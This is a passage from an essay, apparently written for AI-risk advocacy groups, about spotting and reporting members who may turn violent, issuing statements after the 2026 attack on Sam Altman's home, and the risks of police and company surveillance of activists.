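6. Decide whether to offer support, restrict the person's access to the group, or go to the police. Write down the reasons.
7. Agree who will contact the person next, and when.

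In the United States, people can call 911 in an emergency, report a threat that isn't immediate to the FBI's tip line, and call 988 to reach a suicide and crisis line. An international group should keep a similar list for each country where it has members. If organizers know only a username, they can report the account to the company that runs the platform, which may be able to help the police find the person.

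Organizers should **warn a possible target** when someone has named or clearly implied one and there is some reason to think the speaker may act. They should also give a warning if a person who has talked about violence disappears. Usually, they should tell the police first and ask whether the police will pass on the warning. If the police are slow, organizers can call the company's security team themselves. They should report what the person said, when anyone last saw them, and what is still unknown.

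Stop AI warned AI companies about Kirchner and also named him in a public statement, while saying that it knew of no specific threat. The statement reached people the group couldn't contact directly, but it tied his name to an accusation before anyone knew what he intended. A private warning avoids most of this harm and is better when the possible targets are known. Stop AI also used the statement to tell Kirchner that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he hadn't yet "crossed a line you can't come back from". Other groups should include a similar message, because a person who thinks it's too late to turn back has less reason to stop.

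### Banning someone or staying in contact

Deleting a violent post stops it from frightening or encouraging others, and banning its author shows that the group means what it says. Punishment by their own side may also deter people from violence. After an arson attack on a pub put lives at risk, supporters of the Animal Liberation Front withheld the money they usually gave to activists facing trial. Busher and colleagues found no similar attack afterwards, though there may have been other reasons.

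But a banned person may go somewhere where nobody will argue with him or notice a change, and rejection by a group is itself on Meloy's list. Busher and colleagues report that some moderate animal rights activists distanced themselves from the radicals and so lost chances to restrain them. Staying in contact also has risks, because the person may frighten other members or recruit one of them. A volunteer who becomes his only friend has taken on a job that needs a professional.

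Organizers can often suspend someone from a forum without cutting off contact. They can hide his post but keep a copy, and ask one experienced person to keep talking to him privately. Brennan similarly advises people with friends in groups that are going wrong to keep having normal conversations with them and not make them defend the group. When someone asks whether talk of violence will get him banned, a moderator could say, "Yes. Why do you ask?" and follow up in private. Moderators of a server with thousands of members can't talk privately with everyone, so they should save this for people whose messages have already worried them.

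### An invented case

Tom, who is 22, belongs to a campaign's online server. He writes there that he has left university because everyone will be dead by 2030. Maya, a volunteer, messages him privately. He tells her that he sleeps badly and hasn't spoken to his parents for weeks, but that he doesn't want to hurt himself. She helps him find a counsellor and encourages him to ring his mother.

On Thursday he posts that the people running one AI company "deserve whatever they get". A moderator saves the post, hides it and tells him why. When Maya calls him again, he says he was angry and apologizes.

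The following Tuesday he sends another member a private message. He has found out where the company's chief executive parks, he says somebody has to do it, and he asks the member to look after his cat from Saturday. He has now shown pathway behaviour and leakage, and the request about the cat suggests he doesn't expect to come back.

The group has to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of staying silent. Suppose a police report would prevent half of attacks. The probabilities in the table are guesses.

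| Message | Chance of an attack if nobody reports it | Reports needed to prevent one attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday: despair** | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| **Thursday: angry speech** | 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 |
| **Tuesday: apparent intent** | 1 in 50 | 100 |

A false alarm could do real harm. Police officers might frighten Tom or handle him badly, and he might stop talking to Maya. Other members might start hiding their despair for fear that admitting it would lead someone to call the police. *The role of internal brakes* notes that heavy-handed action from outside can also weaken a group's own restraints. But if the group stays silent and Tom is serious, the executive may die, and Tom may die or spend most of his life in prison.

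Suppose the organizers think an attack would be a thousand times worse than a false alarm. They should then report any message that carries more than about a 1 in 500 chance of an attack. The chance for Tuesday's message is ten times that threshold, and the chance for Thursday's is about one two-hundredth of it. The guesses could be wrong by a factor of five without changing either decision.

The member who received Tuesday's message calls the police at once and then tells the group's named contact, who saves the message and alerts the company's security team. The group suspends Tom's posting rights that evening but doesn't ban him, because a sudden ban might cut him off from the only people he is talking to. They also ask the police whether Maya should keep answering him.

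Suppose the police find that Tom has no weapon, no car and no real plan, and take him to a hospital for an assessment. He is furious with the group for weeks. Reporting him was still right, because nobody could have known this on Tuesday. Once the police say it is safe, someone from the group should tell Tom who made the call and why, since he will probably work it out anyway.

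## Speaking after an attack

People began blaming each other for the attack on Altman's home before anyone knew much about the suspect. An organization that warns about extinction from AI may have to comment within hours of another attack, so it should decide in advance what it would say.

### Reactions in April 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) came out the same day. Anthony Aguirre, the nonprofit's CEO, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and wished Altman and his family safety. Stop AI pointed to the warning it had given the suspect on its forum. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz each published a long essay against violence.

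Altman posted a photograph of his husband and their toddler. He wrote that fear of AI was justified but that everyone should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

Others blamed the people who warn about AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology with more than a billion dollars behind it.

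Tan's best evidence is a remark he attributes to a Center for AI Safety spokesperson, that people should "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down". Anyone who says that deserves blame. But most of his other examples are predictions of extinction, and very few people who believe them have attacked anyone, so "predictable" is the wrong word. He also blames the same ideology for the Indianapolis shooting, although the note there was about data centres.

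In response to Altman, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed out that he and other chief executives had talked about AI in existential terms for a decade. In 2025 he compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the language is harmless. If apocalyptic warnings make violence more likely, executives' warnings do too, and they probably reach more people.

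Platformer also criticized Altman's appeal to the democratic process. It argued that people who think they can control AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence, but that OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill and backed an Illinois bill limiting its own liability.

Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, took a more useful position than either side. He thought it was wrong to blame the AI safety community, but said people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action. He told reporters that preventing that mistake has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

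### What to say, and in what order

A statement should **condemn the attack without qualification** in its first sentence. If a speaker says "We don't condone violence, but the companies brought this on themselves", anyone considering a second attack will hear partial agreement. Criticism of the victim can wait, even if it is true. Tan criticizes Soares for tweeting on the night of the attack that Altman was "doing terrible stuff". The rest of the tweet, which Tan doesn't quote, may well have condemned the violence, but those three words were enough for Tan to use against him.

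The statement should also **leave out the attacker's name and writings**, because publicity may encourage imitators. In 2015 Sherry Towers and colleagues studied mass killings with guns in the United States and estimated that each one raised the chance of another for about 13 days and led to at least 0.3 more mass killings on average. They found no such effect for shootings with fewer deaths, which usually get only local coverage.

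Other researchers disagree. James Alan Fox and colleagues compared mass public shootings from 2000 to 2018 with Associated Press coverage and found that shootings greatly increased coverage, but coverage had little effect on the number of shootings soon afterwards. The evidence on suicide is stronger. A 2020 review by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, and that suicides by the same method rose by about 30% when reports described the method. But suicide is different from murder, and attacks over AI are far too rare to study in the same way.

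Individual cases add some support. The man who murdered ten people in Buffalo in 2022 copied much of his manifesto from the one the Christchurch mosque attacker had published three years earlier. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that Altman's alleged attacker wrote that he meant to set an example for others, and that some people online responded with sympathy, including one who suggested that such attacks should happen every night.

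In 2018 the criminologists Adam Lankford and Eric Madfis proposed that the media should stop naming mass killers or showing their pictures, but report everything else. Nobody has shown that this prevents attacks, but a campaign can easily do it. Newspapers will print the name anyway, and they have good reasons to identify a defendant, but a campaign still has reason to leave it out because its followers are more likely than most readers to include someone who shares the attacker's fears. PauseAI's statement neither named the suspect nor quoted him. Tan blames newspapers for amplifying these ideas, but reprinted the suspect's username, several of his posts and part of a poem.

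Next, the statement should precisely **correct false claims about membership**. Tan called the suspect a "PauseAI member" who held "six community roles". PauseAI said that he "had no role", attended no events and took part in no campaigns. Both could be right, because a role on Discord is a label attached to an account, and many servers let users choose their own. PauseAI could have prevented some confusion by explaining the labels. Tan also alleged that PauseAI's moderators had once deleted another member's warning about violent talk, but PauseAI didn't address this in its statement.

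PauseAI also referred to "a lone individual", although two months later the police were still looking for a possible accomplice. A group should say only what it has checked and promise to correct any mistakes.

It should then **say how it is helping investigators**. PauseAI disclosed its moderator's deletions. Tan still presented them as damning, but they would have looked far worse if someone else had revealed them. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime in the United States. The organizers should tell moderators to keep everything and choose one person to deal with the police.

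Finally, the statement can **restate the risk** briefly, without treating the attack as evidence for it. The attack shows that somebody was frightened or angry, which is no reason to think AI has become more dangerous. PauseAI overstated the agreement among researchers when it described concern about advanced AI as the consensus of the field's foremost experts. Leaving out how much researchers disagree is especially unwise in a week when critics are checking every line.

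Campaigners should be especially careful about arguing that governments must regulate AI to prevent more attacks. Researchers can reasonably make this argument. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026) quotes Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who wrote the study on the "accountability gap" and thinks that rules making AI companies answerable for harm would also work as counterterrorism. But when a group that wants those rules makes the same argument, it can sound like a threat, and it lets the attacker claim that his violence worked.

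Here is a statement for an invented case:

> We condemn last night's attack, and nothing about AI excuses it. We're relieved that nobody was hurt, and we wish the family safety. The man the police have arrested posted 12 messages on our public forum over the past year, and we warned him about one of them. As far as we know, he never came to an event or worked with us. We've saved all 12 messages and offered them to the police, and we'll correct this statement if we learn more. We still think AI could kill everyone, and the attack doesn't make that any more or less likely. We'll keep working peacefully for a law. We ask anyone who is worried about what someone might do to tell us, or to call the police first if anyone could be in danger.

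### Whether to pause campaigning

There are good reasons to pause some activities, such as protests, for a few days. After someone throws a firebomb at a chief executive's house or threatens to burn down the company's office, employees may find even a peaceful crowd outside frightening. The police may be busy, and a second troubled person might join the protest. British politicians did this in June 2016, after a far-right extremist murdered the MP Jo Cox a week before the referendum on leaving the European Union. Both sides suspended their campaigns for about three days and then resumed them.

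A long pause is harder to justify because it suggests that the campaign was responsible and lets any stranger shut down a peaceful movement by attacking someone. It also leaves frightened members with nothing to do. PauseAI argued that the alternative to organized, peaceful movements is not silence but "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". This claim is untested, but the concern is reasonable when a group suddenly goes quiet.

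A campaign could therefore postpone protests at the victim's company for about a week and announce when they will resume. Letters to legislators, research and support for members can continue as usual.

Saying nothing is riskier than making a statement. A group may keep quiet because its lawyers advised it to, or because it thinks its opposition to violence is obvious. Outsiders can't tell these reasons from approval, and neither can a member who is wondering whether the attacker had a point. A late or reluctant condemnation has a similar problem, because people will assume the group gave in to public pressure. A group with no connection to the attacker can keep its statement to two sentences.

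### The "anti-tech" label

The authorities also responded to the attacks. In May 2026 WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where federal and local police share intelligence. In one report, New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that upheaval caused by AI over the next five years could fuel large protests that turn into "civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED did not find the "anti-tech" label in the public guides to extremism from the FBI or Homeland Security, so it may not be official federal policy.

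The New York report also discussed the Zizians and warned that "paranoid views regarding AI" might spread after their trial. It described those views as including the belief that powerful AI is coming soon and that people must make sure it respects human morality, which is roughly what many AI safety researchers believe.

The police say they aren't investigating opinions. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend violence and other federal crimes (*The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*). But the same article reported that several fusion centers were watching town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centers. A Philadelphia fusion center's report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) confirmed was genuine, described extremists as "likely interested in targeting" data centers. A police spokesman told The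 Intercept that such assessments don't describe lawful activity as criminal (*Cops Are Spying on People Who Criticize AI Data Centers Online*).

In September the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers the goals of a foreign power in public, including at a demonstration, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning named no particular protests. In *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, Klippenstein (2026) infers that it was aimed at opponents of AI, because two days earlier President Trump had begun calling their opposition a Chinese conspiracy. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

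### Anthropic's monitoring

The same month, Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists and predict incidents. He relied on job advertisements, earlier press reports and a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) spread the story further.

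In the podcast, one manager said a contractor had given Anthropic an hour's notice that a protest would start early, so that an executive could use a hotel's service entrance. A security manager said the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative" work on threats. None of the quotations from Anthropic's staff include the term "pre-crime". One job advertisement was for someone to investigate threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism". This is the most troubling detail, because it lists activism, a lawful activity, as a threat. Boguslaw did not show that Anthropic keeps files on peaceful critics.

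Anthropic did not answer his request for comment. In July it had told *The Wall Street Journal*, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", which it said helped it notice escalation early. According to the *Journal*, Anthropic was already tracking several of the people whose conduct it later reported to the police.

According to *The San Francisco Standard*, Anthropic reported a man to the police after he told Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". He later said he was joking. A weapon and a named target are good reasons to call the police. But Anthropic then refused to show officers the messages, citing its own policy. This refusal made it harder for the police to assess the danger and for the man to show that he had been joking.

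### Security and its side effects

The case for monitoring is serious. Prosecutors say the man accused of attacking Altman's home had a list of other executives. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centres. Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (GNET, 2026) cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults, though the study concerns attitudes rather than acts. Guarding a few famous executives isn't enough, because it can also move the danger elsewhere. Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to turn to local politicians, power substations and researchers on open campuses.

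Lubrano also wants companies to assess threats and protect their staff. But he warns that treating lawful critics as a security problem "only amplifies the narratives of the most radical factions", who already say that technology exists to control people. He thinks ignoring or repressing ordinary concerns could push some people toward extremism. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI reflect public concern rather than extremism.

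This warning rests on argument rather than measurement. It fits Waco, where pressure confirmed what believers expected, and Veilleux-Lepage's claim that the most consistent precondition for violence is the belief that institutions are closed. But the pooled radicalization studies give that claim little support. Surveillance of peaceful critics may radicalize only a handful of people, or none.

A more immediate harm of treating a whole movement as extremist is that its members may be less willing to report someone who worries them. Stop AI's members might not have reported Kirchner if they had thought the police regarded all of them as extremists. A call from someone who knows the person is far more useful to the police than a list of who spoke at a town hall.

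Police and security teams can keep most of the benefit of monitoring by starting with conduct, such as a threat, a weapon or an attempt to find someone's home, and keeping opinions and meeting attendance out of their files. A company that tracks "persons of interest" could also publish what puts someone on the list, how long they stay on it, and who outside the company checks the decisions.
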